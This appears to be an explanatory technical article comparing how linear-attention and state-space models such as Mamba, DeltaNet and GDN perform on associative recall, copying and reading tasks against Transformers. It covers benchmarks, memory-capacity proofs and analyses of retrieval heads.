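Similar tests had misled researchers before. Associative recall means using a cue to retrieve something that appeared with it earlier in the text. Researchers used to measure it with a short list of random pairs followed by one query. Several linear-time designs that combine gating with convolutions, such as H3 and Hyena, solved this test perfectly. Yet when Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained such models on ordinary text in *Zoology* (2023), they trailed Transformers by up to 2.1 points of perplexity.

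They traced most of that gap to one kind of token. Suppose "Tim Rice" appears early in a document and "Tim" appears again later. The next token, "Rice", is easy to predict for a model that can look up the earlier mention and hard for one that cannot. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a two-token pair that had already appeared in the same text, excluding pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data because a model could have memorised those. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text and accounted for 82% of the average gap. For example, an RWKV model of about 350 million parameters had a perplexity of 3.82 on these tokens, compared with 1.98 for a similar Transformer, but was slightly better on all the others (10.51 against 10.62).

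The older test had missed this because it contained a single query, always in the same position, and drew on a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text calls for many lookups at unpredictable places, with a vocabulary of many thousands. The researchers therefore designed multi-query associative recall (MQAR). An input might list the pairs

A 4, B 3, C 6, F 1, E 2

and then give the keys again in another order: A, C, F, E, B. The correct outputs are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Because the pairs are random, the weights cannot contain the answers, and because any key may come back at any time, the model has to keep all the pairs. Arora and colleagues trained small two-layer models on sequences of up to 512 tokens. A Transformer with token vectors of 64 numbers solved every length. The gated-convolution models needed vectors about as long as the sequence before they exceeded 90%.

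Newer designs do much better, so researchers have made the test longer. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) uses up to 1,024 pairs in a sequence of 4,096 tokens, and a random guess has a 1 in 8,192 chance of being right. One of its linear designs answered 99.9% of queries correctly with 256 pairs, 95.5% with 512 and 57.2% with 1,024.

The link to perplexity has also weakened. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, repeated the analysis of recall tokens with four recent designs at about 340 million parameters: GLA, DeltaNet (the delta rule without fading), GDN, and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a GDN variant with a separate decay rate for each channel. The four had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 higher than softmax attention's on recall tokens, while the difference on other tokens ranged from -0.02 to +0.04. Recall tokens made up only 1.7% of the sample,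 partly because the text and tokenizer differed from those in the 2023 work. The recall weakness therefore adds only about 0.002 to 0.004 to the average loss, which raises perplexity by less than half a percent. KDA's average loss was lower than softmax attention's, so a modern linear model can match a Transformer's perplexity and still be clearly worse at recall.

The recall deficit is also concentrated where the text supplies an exact cue to something far back, which is the situation that MQAR imitates. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked at rare tokens that reappeared at least 512 tokens after their first mention. The linear models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 higher than softmax attention's when the preceding token was the same both times, but only 0.02 to 0.20 higher when it was different.

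MQAR isolates one operation, and researchers can make it as hard as they like. Its main limitation is that the models train on the test itself, so a high score shows what a design can learn to store when nothing else competes for its memory. Language models learn from text in which recall seldom helps. In the same study, single linear layers trained on MQAR recalled thousands of pairs, but the pretrained linear models still trailed attention models on distant recall tokens.

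### Phone books and copying

The phone-book test that NVIDIA's Mamba models failed comes from *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024). It uses made-up entries such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777" and gives two solved examples before the question. The paper compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity, but on lists of 70 or more entries the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion.

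Waleffe and colleagues observed that the wrong answers from NVIDIA's 8B Mamba models usually had several correct digits in the right positions. The models had kept an approximate record of each entry, which the researchers call fuzzy memory. Because the test counts only fully correct numbers, it can make a gradual loss of detail look like a sudden collapse.

A low score could mean that the state had no room for the list or that the model never learned to store it properly. Naming the person before the list helps to tell these apart, because the model then has to keep only one entry. Waleffe and colleagues found that this raised the Mamba models' accuracy, but that it still dropped at lengths below 4,096 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues tried a similar change with small models trained on the lookup task itself. Mamba did poorly on strings longer than the 30 tokens it had trained on when the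 key came at the end, but stayed perfect on longer strings when the key came at the beginning. A recurrent model can thus learn to pick out the relevant item when its training rewards that, but the NVIDIA models did not learn to do it reliably from pretraining on ordinary text.

Copying is the extreme case because the model must retain every token. Jelassi and colleagues gave the pretrained models two copies of a web passage and the first word of a third, then scored whether they reproduced the whole passage. Even the smallest Pythia did far better than the largest Mamba. Both families did worse when the words of the passage were shuffled, and the largest Mamba then scored zero on 300-token passages. Shuffling removes the predictability that lets a model rebuild some of an ordinary passage from an incomplete record. In a separate experiment, models of about 160 million parameters were trained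 only to copy random letters, and Transformers needed roughly one hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. Jelassi and colleagues also proved a limit on how long a random string any fixed-size memory can copy, but noted that the larger Mamba models had enough bits to store the passages they failed to copy.

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured copying token by token, giving the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. With a source passage of 2,048 tokens, a pretrained softmax model predicted 95.4% of the copied tokens and a pretrained DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy was close to the 50% it achieved without the source. After further training on copying alone, the same model copied 4,096 tokens with 99.8% accuracy, but it became much worse as a general language model. Its accuracy on text it had not seen before dropped from 49.4% to 22.4%.

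Copying and phone-book tests therefore measure what a model learned in pretraining, and a low score from a pretrained model does not establish how much its state could hold. These tests are also unlike most uses of a language model. Jelassi and colleagues call copying unrealistic, and present it as the extreme form of the selective copying that question answering requires.

### Questions about a passage

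Reading-comprehension tests are closer to real use, but they show a smaller gap. Allen-Zhu tested models on Just Read Twice (JRT), six datasets in which a model answers questions about a supplied text or extracts facts from it. Prompts contain at most 2,048 tokens. The Transformers with Canon layers beat the best linear model by about 3 points at every size, and plain Llama also beat all the linear models. At 8B, the Transformer with Canon layers scored 64.8, plain Llama 64.7 and the best linear model 62.1.

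Part of the reason is that these scores mix several skills. A model that already knows the answer to a general-knowledge question can get it right despite poor recall. JRT also scores each dataset a second time with the whole prompt repeated, so that a recurrent model processes the document again after it has the question. So half the average comes from a format designed to help linear models, which probably narrows the gap.

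The wording of the question also matters. Lindqvist and Orvieto edited the documents for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, replacing the right answer with a different one so that a model could give the new answer only by using the text. With the original questions, their softmax model gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and KDA 14.4%. When they ended the prompt with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, softmax attention rose to 73.8% and KDA to 60.3%, widening the gap from 2 points to 13.5. When neither model uses the document much, a small gap is weak evidence of how well either could recall from it.

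Jelassi and colleagues grouped SQuAD questions by the length of the paragraph in the prompt. The 2.8B Mamba and Pythia models were comparable on short paragraphs, but Mamba's score dropped faster as the paragraphs got longer. This supports the other results, but it is weak evidence on its own because the test used only 50 questions.

*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) tests recall combined with simple reasoning. It scatters statements such as "Mary traveled to the office" through the text of books and asks questions such as "Where is Mary?" Harder questions need two or three statements. To locate the milk, for instance, a model has to combine "Mary got the milk there" with a later sentence about where Mary went. In Allen-Zhu's runs, averaged over five kinds of question on texts of up to 4,000 tokens, the 8B Transformer with Canon layers scored 55.3, plain Llama 51.3 and the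 best linear model 44.8.

That is the largest gap on any of the established suites that Allen-Zhu used, but it is unstable. At 1.3B, every linear model beat plain Llama, which scored 36.0, but Llama with Canon layers scored highest, at 45.3. The questions are also hard for reasons unrelated to memory. When Kuratov and colleagues tested a range of language models with no filler, the median accuracy was 99% when the answer needed one fact, 64% with two and 38% with three. A low BABILong score can therefore come from weak reasoning as easily as from weak recall. Training on the task also changes the results. Among the models that Kuratov and colleagues fine-tuned on BABILong, a Mamba with only 130 million parameters gave the best overall results, although it became extremely slow on texts longer than 128,000 tokens.

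### Two steps without writing anything down

Allen-Zhu's two-hop test measures reasoning without long text. The whole prompt is seven short sentences plus a brief instruction. The model has to find who was born in the same year as the person in the question, and then give that year. Guessing would score 33.3%, and every model in the smaller runs scored at chance level.

Allen-Zhu repeated the test with the models trained on a trillion tokens. Even without filler, every model except the 8B Transformers stayed within 5 points of guessing. The 8B Transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of filler. Since all the models answer the one-step question almost perfectly at this length, the difficulty must be in the second step. Adding worked examples to the prompt or using different facts had no noticeable effect, and several hybrids trained in a similar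 setting were also unreliable.

Even at this scale the test cannot rank architectures, because almost all of the scores are at the floor, which would hide any difference in how fast the designs learn. The near-perfect needle scores would also hide such differences. Small differences around 33% are hard to interpret too, since 1,000 questions leave a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The 8B Transformers' 50% suggests that they learn the skill sooner than the linear models, but it comes from a single size and, by Allen-Zhu's standard, is not yet reliable.

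These models fail when they must do both lookups at once, without writing down the intermediate answer. They might still solve the problem with written steps, which this test does not measure. If the prompt first asked who shares the person's birth year, and then asked for that person's year, the task would become two simple lookups.

Training larger models would be an expensive way to get a ranking, and Allen-Zhu expects that a model trained at a scale large enough to learn two-step reasoning would still perform at chance on three-step reasoning. The alternative is to train small models on synthetic data that contains plenty of examples of the skill. In such experiments, with fewer than 100 million parameters, a Transformer with Canon layers quickly became almost perfect at a multi-step retrieval task, while Mamba-2, GLA and GDN, also with Canon layers, struggled to reach 99% even on its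 one- and two-step versions. Each run costs a hundredth to a thousandth as much as a large one. These experiments can rank designs by how quickly they learn from abundant examples, but they cannot show how much web text a large model would need to learn the same skill.

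## Is the fixed-size memory too small?

A fixed-size state provably runs out of room on long enough texts, whereas a Transformer's KV cache grows with the text. This is the simplest explanation for linear models' poor recall, but the 8B linear models in Allen-Zhu's birth-year test failed on texts thousands of times shorter than the proof requires.

### What exact copying requires

Suppose a model receives n random tokens from a vocabulary V and must then output the same tokens in the same order. Jelassi and colleagues proved how much memory this takes. Once the model has processed the last token, its state is all that remains of the text. The weights do not help, because they are the same for every text. If the software always picks the most likely next token, each possible state leads to exactly one output, so a model with M possible states can copy at most M different texts. There are |V|ⁿ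 possible texts, and a memory of b bits has 2ᵇ possible states, so copying every text requires

b ≥ n log₂|V|

For example, a vocabulary of two letters allows eight texts of three letters. A two-bit state has four possible settings, so the model must fail on at least half of the texts.

The proof places no limit on the number of weights or the computation per token, so it still applies to a bigger network or a better update rule. It covers linear attention, RWKV, RetNet and Mamba. It also shows that once the state is too small, each missing bit halves the share of texts that the model can copy. The drop is this steep partly because a copy with any error counts as a failure, even though a state that lacks the bits for just one token could still reproduce all the others.

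Transformers need this memory too, and their cache provides it. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer Transformer that copies by finding the previous place where the last few tokens occurred and outputting the token that followed. It can fail only if a run of that length repeats. For 4,096 random tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256, matching on two tokens fails less than about 0.1% of the time. This construction's cache is close to the theoretical minimum size, but real caches are much larger. Llama 3 8B stores about a million bits for each token, although 17 bits are enough to identify it.

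Ordinary text needs less memory than random tokens because it is partly predictable. For a model with a perplexity of 10 per token, each token carries about 3.3 bits of new information on average, so the memory bound for 4,096 tokens drops from about 69,500 bits to about 13,600.

### How many associations a matrix can hold

The copying bound doesn't account for how a model reads its memory. Linear attention multiplies the state by a query, which limits exact recall much more strictly. The toy head from the first section stored 10 under the key (1, 0), 20 under (0, 1) and 30 under (0.6, 0.8). The last key equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so any matrix that returns 10 and 20 for the first two keys must return 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 22 for the last one. No update rule can therefore make the head return all three stored values exactly.

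In general, if a key is a weighted sum of other keys, the matrix returns the same weighted sum of their values, so that key's value cannot be set freely. If no key is a weighted sum of the others, the keys are linearly independent, and a matrix can return any chosen value for each of them. One such matrix is the sum of the grids v_j u_jᵀ, where each u_j is perpendicular to every key except k_j and has a dot product of 1 with k_j. This matrix returns exactly v_j for k_j because every other term is zero. At most d keys of length d can be linearly independent, so a head with keys of length 128 can hold at most 128 arbitrary associations exactly.

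Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, express this limit through the rank of the state, the number of independent directions in the matrix. They show that the rank cannot exceed the number of independent keys or independent values the head has written. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the limit takes effect over time, for both plain linear attention and the delta rule. Each of the first d keys can have its own direction. After that, every write overlaps with older ones, so the head must either damage old content or discard the new.

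But a language model only needs the right token to score higher than the rest, so a head can store more than d associations if some error is acceptable. If the third value in the toy example had been 20, the output of 22 would still have been closer to it than to any other value.

Linear storage also uses bits inefficiently. In Allen-Zhu's 8B linear models, each head of GLA5 and GDN2 has a state of 128 × 256 numbers, which take up 524,288 bits at 16 bits each. Storing one token exactly under each of 128 keys holds only about 2,200 bits of information, or 0.4% of the state's size. A head can therefore run out of independent keys while using only a small fraction of its capacity in bits.

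### Writing out the reasoning does not restore lost information

Models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a technique known as chain of thought. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, studied whether this could make up for a small memory in recurrent models whose memory grows more slowly than the text, which includes every model with a fixed-size state. They proved that for long enough texts, even with unlimited written reasoning, such models cannot reliably return the token at a given position, return the token that followed a given one, or decide whether a token occurred more than a given number of times. Transformers of constant size can do all of these tasks.

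In the proof, Ann runs the model over the text and hands Bob the state, and only Bob knows the question. Bob can then run the model for as long as he likes, with any number of written steps. Since Ann did not know the question, the state must contain the answer to every question Bob might have, which amounts to the whole text. The written steps depend only on the state and the question, so they cannot recover information missing from the state.

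Ye (2026), in *Limitations and Comparisons of Attention Mechanisms*, gives this argument in a form that applies directly to linear attention. The task is to look up one entry in a table of n entries, each with one of n possible values. With L layers, H heads per layer, keys of length d and p bits per number, the model must satisfy

L · H · d(d + 1) · p ≥ n log₂ n

The left side of the inequality is the size of the state in bits, including the running sum of keys that the 2020 design uses for its division. A linear-attention model with the shape of Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and keys of length 128, so its state takes up about 270 million bits at 16-bit precision. The inequality therefore rules out only tables with more than about 11.5 million entries. One layer of full attention can do the lookup with dimensions that grow far more slowly than n, but those dimensions don't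 include its cache, which has an entry for every token.

Wen and colleagues extended the limit to a problem that does not look like recall. The model receives a list of connections between points and must decide whether they form a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. Suppose there are two hubs, and each ordinary point connects to one of them. A final connection then joins two consecutively numbered points, k and k + 1. The result is a tree only if they belong to different hubs. Because this connection comes last and could join any consecutive pair, the model must have kept track of whether each such pair shares a hub.

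Chain of thought still makes recurrent models more powerful. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Wen and colleagues proved that constant-size recurrent models can solve some problems only if they write out their steps before answering. The extra steps give the model more computation but don't let it reread the original text.

They also proved that either of two additions closes the gap. In one, the model writes a search pattern, and software finds the first match in the earlier text and adds it to the model's input. The search has to be more flexible than asking which token followed a given one. If every second token is the same filler, that question returns only filler or the same first match each time, so the model cannot use it to reach an arbitrary position. The other addition is a single attention layer after the recurrent ones. With either addition and chain of thought,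 a simple recurrent model can in principle solve any problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. Both work because the whole text stays available, either as text to search or as a cache. The researchers do not present the search method as a practical solution, since no training data exist for it.

Wen and colleagues trained Mamba and Transformer models with 0.5 to 2 million parameters on the tree problem, using graphs of 16, 32 and 64 points. Neither architecture learned it without written steps. With them, the Transformers consistently did better than Mamba, whose accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew. With search, every model was close to perfect, and Mamba with one attention layer performed about as well as the Transformers.

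Wen and colleagues describe these results as consistent with their theory, but the theorem does not predict a failure at this size. For the graphs in the proof, the state needs to record only 61 bits for 64 points, which would fit into four 16-bit numbers. They also use NVIDIA's phone-book results to illustrate the limit, but a phone book of 1,000 tokens contains at most about 18,000 bits, even with a vocabulary of 260,000 tokens, and an 8B Mamba model has a state of millions of numbers. Something other than the size of the state must have caused these failures.

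An experiment with HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, helps to rule out text length as the cause. Wen and colleagues compared a 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer with a Mamba model and a hybrid that were both trained to imitate it. They took 350 questions that all three models answered correctly when given only the two relevant paragraphs, then added up to six irrelevant paragraphs. With the paragraphs in random order, Mamba's accuracy dropped the most, and the hybrid, with just four attention layers, did much better. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, all three models' accuracy stayed stable. The total amount of text was the same in both cases, so Mamba had trouble retaining the relevant facts while it processed other material.

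### Is there a faster way to compute exact attention?

A fixed-size state would be unnecessary if software could compute softmax attention exactly without comparing every pair of tokens. In *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved that if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true, no algorithm can compute softmax attention exactly in substantially less than quadratic time. SETH is a conjecture about the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of logical rules. According to the conjecture, no algorithm for this problem is substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ settings.

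Their proof turns a search problem into an attention problem. Given two sets of n vectors made of zeros and ones, the task is to decide whether any vector from one set has a dot product of at least t with any vector from the other. The proof uses one set as queries and the other as keys, and multiplies the scores by 2 ln n before taking the exponential. With n = 1,000, raising a dot product by 1 multiplies its term by a million, so a thousand pairs that just miss the threshold add up to only a thousandth of the term from a single pair that meets it. The size of the outputs therefore shows whether such a pair exists, and a fast attention algorithm would solve the search problem equally fast. The bound also holds for approximate answers, as long as each output must be within a fixed percentage of the true one.

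However, the assumption is false. SETH implies the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, so refuting the weaker conjecture also refutes SETH. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, reported that AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, OpenAI also published a version of its proof in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. A theorem that assumes SETH therefore no longer establishes anything about attention on its own.

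The reduction is still valid. It starts from the Orthogonal Vectors problem, which asks whether two sets of binary vectors contain a pair, one from each set, with a dot product of zero. SETH implied that this problem takes near-quadratic time, and the problem could still be that hard even though SETH is false. The bound on attention now depends on the separate conjecture that it is. In 2025, the best known algorithms for Orthogonal Vectors were substantially faster than quadratic only for very short vectors, with length proportional to log n.

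Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, found an algorithm for keys of a fixed length d whose running time grows roughly as n^(2−1/d). This is a real improvement for keys of two or three numbers. For keys of length 128 and a text of a million tokens, it would reduce running time by about 10%, before counting slower-growing factors that would probably cancel the gain. They also proved that the standard method is close to optimal when the keys are long relative to the text, assuming a stronger version of the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture rather than SETH.

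An earlier algorithm by Alman and Song takes nearly linear time but works only when the entries of the queries and keys are small. Small entries make the attention weights nearly uniform, so the algorithm doesn't cover cases where attention concentrates on a few tokens, which is what makes softmax attention useful for recall.

Even a fast algorithm for full attention would reduce only the computation, not the memory. Full attention can copy a text of any length, so any method that reproduces its outputs one token at a time needs a memory that grows with the text. This follows from Jelassi and colleagues' copying bound, which doesn't depend on any conjecture.

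### The numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model

The proofs concern texts that grow without limit, so whether they matter in practice depends on the size of the state. Allen-Zhu's 8B linear models have a state of 33.6 million numbers, or 537 million bits at 16 bits per number. A KV cache reaches that size after only 512 tokens, but it uses far more bits than copying requires. The table below compares the state with the amount of information in various inputs, counting 16.97 bits per token for the vocabulary of 128,256.

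| What the state must hold | Bits needed | Share of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Five names of eight tokens each, with birth years | about 710 | 0.0001% |
| All the tokens of a 600-token prompt | 10,200 | 0.002% |
| 4,096 random tokens | 69,500 | 0.013% |
| 128,000 random tokens | 2.2 million | 0.4% |
| One million random tokens | 17 million | 3.2% |

By this count, exact copying becomes impossible only beyond about 32 million tokens. If the model could use only one bit of each number, the limit would still be about 2 million tokens.

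The first two rows apply to the birth-year test, in which the linear models already made mistakes with 500 tokens of filler. Allen-Zhu argues that memory size is unlikely to be the cause, because five names and years take up so little space. The model does not know in advance which five sentences will matter, but its state could store the entire prompt, including the filler, about 50,000 times over (second row).

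The limit on associations is a better reason for doubt, but the model has enough room for the test by this measure too, provided that it spreads the content across heads or does not write the filler. Each head can hold 128 exact associations, so a head that writes one for every token runs out of independent keys about a fifth of the way through a 600-token prompt. But a layer of GLA5 or GDN2 has 32 heads, which could hold 4,096 associations if they divided the tokens between them, and the 32 layers together could hold 131,072.

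Allen-Zhu's results across model sizes also fit this view, though less decisively. Larger models generally did better, but their state also grew, from 12.6 million numbers at 1.3B parameters to 20.4 million at 3B and 33.6 million at 8B, so the improvement could come from either more memory or better learning. However, with 2,000 tokens of filler, GLA5 with Canon layers did worse at 8B than at 3B, although its state was 65% larger. An experiment that changed only the size of the state would show which explanation is right, but Allen-Zhu kept state size matched across the linear models.

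Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying experiment is stronger evidence because their DeltaNet learned to copy 4,096 tokens through extra training alone, with the same state size. The pretrained model must therefore have failed for a reason other than state size.

Capacity thus explains much less of the gap than the proofs might suggest. It cannot account for errors in recalling five birth years, looking up numbers in NVIDIA's 500-token phone books, or copying a few thousand tokens. It is a plausible cause when small models train directly on a recall task and still get worse as the number of pairs rises, as in the larger versions of MQAR. It could also matter for a model of this size on texts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, if a user might ask about any part of the text. The state would have enough bits to store such a text, but not enough independent keys to give each token an exact entry.

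### How much of the state trained models use

Measurements from 2026 show that much of the space in models' states is barely used, whereas a model running out of memory should have a full state. Nazari and Rusch examined the singular values of the state in a pretrained DeltaNet with 370 million parameters. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix responds along each of its independent directions. Their measure of effective rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A state with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 103/100 = 1.03, out of a possible 4. A few directions dominated the DeltaNet's state in a similar way.

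This imbalance can damage recall as well as waste space. If a query points along a weak direction and a small error in it points along a strong one, the state amplifies the error. In the example, the relative error in the output could be ten times the relative error in the query.

Nazari and Rusch then removed part of the keys and queries from trained models, which shrinks the state. In models from 370 million to 7 billion parameters, and in a hybrid with 9 billion, they could often halve the state with only a modest rise in perplexity, even before further training. This is good evidence that the models had unused space for ordinary prediction, but weaker evidence about recall, which barely affects perplexity. In their long-context tests, the pure linear models struggled with distant recall, while the hybrid could still retrieve, possibly because of its attention layers.

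Sun and colleagues looked at Qwen3-Next, a large hybrid from Alibaba in which most layers are linear. They measured rank by counting every singular value above one ten-thousandth of the largest, a looser measure that would give the example state its full rank of 4. By this count, the rank climbed to its upper limit in about half the heads and stayed close to zero in the rest. The same heads had high rank on ordinary prose, computer code and mathematics, so the split came from training and not from the input.

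Qwen3-Next's reasoning depended on its low-rank heads, while many of the high-rank heads, which had the fullest states, were redundant. Removing some of the redundant heads cut cache memory by 38.9% and largely preserved accuracy. Qwen3-Next also has full-attention layers that can look up earlier tokens directly, so a purely linear model might not tolerate the same cuts.

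## If the memory is large enough, why is recall unreliable?

The state of an 8B linear model is large enough to hold many thousands of copies of a 600-token prompt, yet such models still give wrong birth years from prompts of that length. One likely reason is that the question comes last, after the model has already kept or discarded each fact.

### The order of the text

*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads the Wikipedia article on Galileo and is then asked when he moved to Florence. The model would need to keep only one fact from the article if the question came first, but because the article comes first, any of its facts could turn out to be the answer.

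Arora and colleagues made this precise with set disjointness, a classic problem in the theory of communication that asks whether two sets have an element in common. In their version, the model receives set A and then set B, and must output the element they share:

7 11 17 16 4 6 9 * 8 1 5 6 → 6

A model that processes the text from left to right must hold all of set A when set B begins, so the length of the first set determines how much memory it needs. Small models of Based, a design that combines linear attention with gated convolutions, were trained on sets of up to 1,024 tokens. They were more accurate when the shorter set came first, and the difference tended to be larger in models with smaller states. The accuracy of a variant that could use the whole input at once depended much less on the order.

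### Repeating the prompt

The proposed remedy is to repeat the prompt, as in the JRT tests, so that the document appears again after the question. This requires no change to the model. In theory, the memory needed to solve set disjointness in a single pass grows with the larger set, but with two passes a version of Based needs memory proportional only to the smaller set. Models built only from gated convolutions don't get this saving from repetition.

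Tests of this idea used the six question-answering and extraction datasets that Allen-Zhu later used as the JRT suite, with prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens before repetition. The table shows average accuracy for some of the models. The three models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the same text.

| Model | Training tokens | Prompt given once | Prompt given twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1.3B | 50 billion | 47.8 | 57.8 |
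| Based, 1.3B | 50 billion | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Mamba, 1.3B | 50 billion | 34.7 | 46.5 |
| Mamba, 2.8B | 300 billion | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 300 billion | 48.9 | 58.8 |

The paper reports an average gain of 11.0 points across 16 recurrent models, but two of the 16 are Transformers. Those two gained 9.3 points on average, compared with 11.3 for the 14 recurrent models. Repetition therefore helps Transformers too and narrows the gap only slightly. For the Mamba and the Transformer trained on the same 50 billion tokens, the gap fell from 13.1 points to 11.3. Transformers probably benefit because they also process the document before the question, so the vectors they store for the document cannot depend on the question.

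Repeating the prompt doubles its length, so a linear-time model takes only about twice as long to process it. Arora and colleagues measured 11.9 times the throughput of a fast attention implementation on prompts of 32,000 tokens. In a conversation, though, each new question about the document would need another pass over it.

The JRT-RNN architecture applies the same idea by processing the prompt without a left-to-right restriction, then generating its answer token by token as usual. At 360 million parameters, it improved average accuracy by 13.7 points and reached 99% of a Transformer's quality, compared with 6.9 points and 96% at 1.3 billion. This suggests that order matters more to small models than the repetition results imply, although JRT-RNN also changes the training loss, so the gain may not come from order alone.

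Prompt order cannot fully explain recall errors on short prompts, because a model with enough memory could store every token of a 600-token prompt and retrieve the right one after reading the question. NVIDIA's Mamba models also still made mistakes when the name came before the phone book. To find out what goes wrong inside a model, researchers have examined the individual heads that do the retrieving.

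### How a Transformer finds the right letter

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced this process on multiple-choice questions. One example asks for the central node of 802.11 wireless operations and offers four answers: A. WPA, B. Access Point, C. WAP and D. Access Port. The model must output a letter, so besides knowing the answer, it has to find which letter is next to that answer in the prompt.

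Two kinds of attention head do this together. In an earlier layer, a gather head collects each option into a single token. For example, the line break at the end of "B. Access Point" attends to the tokens of that line, so its vector combines the letter B with the content of the answer. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the last token of the prompt, after "Answer:", compares that token's query with the four line breaks and puts most of its weight on the one whose content fits the question. The vector it retrieves contains the letter, which later computation turns into the output.

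To find these heads in Llama 3.1 8B, Bick and colleagues removed layers one at a time, starting from the end. Accuracy fell steadily on six tests of knowledge and common sense that score the full text of each answer. MMLU accuracy barely changed until they removed one particular layer, and then it collapsed. The smallest model that still did well on MMLU had about 4 billion parameters, and they found that it depended on its last two layers. They switched off every head in those layers except one gather head and one aggregate head, and the pruned model still scored 66.3%. Then they switched off those two as well, separately and together.

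They did the same with two Mamba models. Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the original Mamba design, and Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives MMLU accuracy, where guessing would score 25%.

| Heads active in the two critical layers | Llama 3.1 8B, pruned | Llamba-8B, pruned | Falcon-Mamba-7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 58.9% | 52.3% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 42.2% | 35.9% |
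| Gather only | 25.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Removing either head from the pruned Llama reduced it to guessing on MMLU, but its average on the knowledge tests stayed at about 39%. The full model averages 68.5% on those tests, so the pruned model had lost much of its knowledge but could still pass MMLU with both heads in place. Bick and colleagues conclude that MMLU depends more on retrieval from the prompt than on knowledge.

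The collapse is so complete partly because pruning had already removed the spare heads. In the full Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the ten most important retrieval heads lowered MMLU accuracy only from 68.1% to 61.9%, while disabling twenty lowered it to 38.1%. The same pair of heads also matters outside multiple choice. Given a list of 20 words paired with numbers and asked for one of the numbers, the full model answered 85.6% of prompts correctly, compared with 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head.

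Another experiment tested whether the heads work as described. It restricted the gather heads to tokens within one option and the aggregate heads to the tokens that end each option. With only those connections, all three pruned models matched the original models' MMLU accuracy. The Mamba models had therefore learned the same two-step procedure as the Transformer.

### Blurred lookups in Mamba

A Mamba layer's output at each token is a weighted sum of what earlier tokens wrote to the state, so the layer has implied attention weights even though it does not compute them. Bick and colleagues found that these weights were smoother than a Transformer's. Mamba's gather heads picked up tokens from outside the option they were summarising, and its aggregate heads put weight on the right line breaks but also on the tokens around them.

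They attribute the blur to the recurrent state changing gradually from token to token. The blur may also arise because Mamba-2's update resembles linear attention, which lacks the exponential that lets softmax attention single out one token.

Mamba models compensate by using more heads. One aggregate head was enough for the pruned Llama to keep 98% of its MMLU score, whereas the pruned Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%. Using more heads makes the models more robust to losing some of them. Disabling 30 retrieval heads lowered Llamba-8B's MMLU accuracy from 60.7% to 58.1%, while disabling 30 in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy from 68.1% to 38.7%.

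Bick and colleagues then tested whether weak aggregate heads cause the gap. They trained 32 Mamba-2 layers separately, each to reproduce the output of one Llama layer, and assembled them into a model. It scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. They then put the original Llama layers back one at a time, without further training. Most replacements left the MMLU score unchanged or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring a single head of that layer, the aggregate head from the earlier experiment, raised it to 44%, and adding a second aggregate head produced the rest of the gain.

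This is good evidence about where the imitation failed, but weaker evidence that Mamba layers cannot do the job. Llamba-8B has the same architecture, and its 60.7% on MMLU came from training that also aligned the layers with one another. Layers that learn separately cannot adapt to each other's errors, which may harm an imprecise lookup more than stored knowledge.

### Linear models that pass MMLU

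Allen-Zhu's 64 runs provide independent evidence that a fixed-size state doesn't prevent linear models from building good aggregate heads. On MMLU, the 8B linear models without Canon layers all scored slightly higher than plain Llama. With Canon layers, the best linear model, GDN2, reached 64.0%, compared with 62.4% for the Transformer. A linear model with enough training on good data can therefore match letters to answers as well as a Transformer does.

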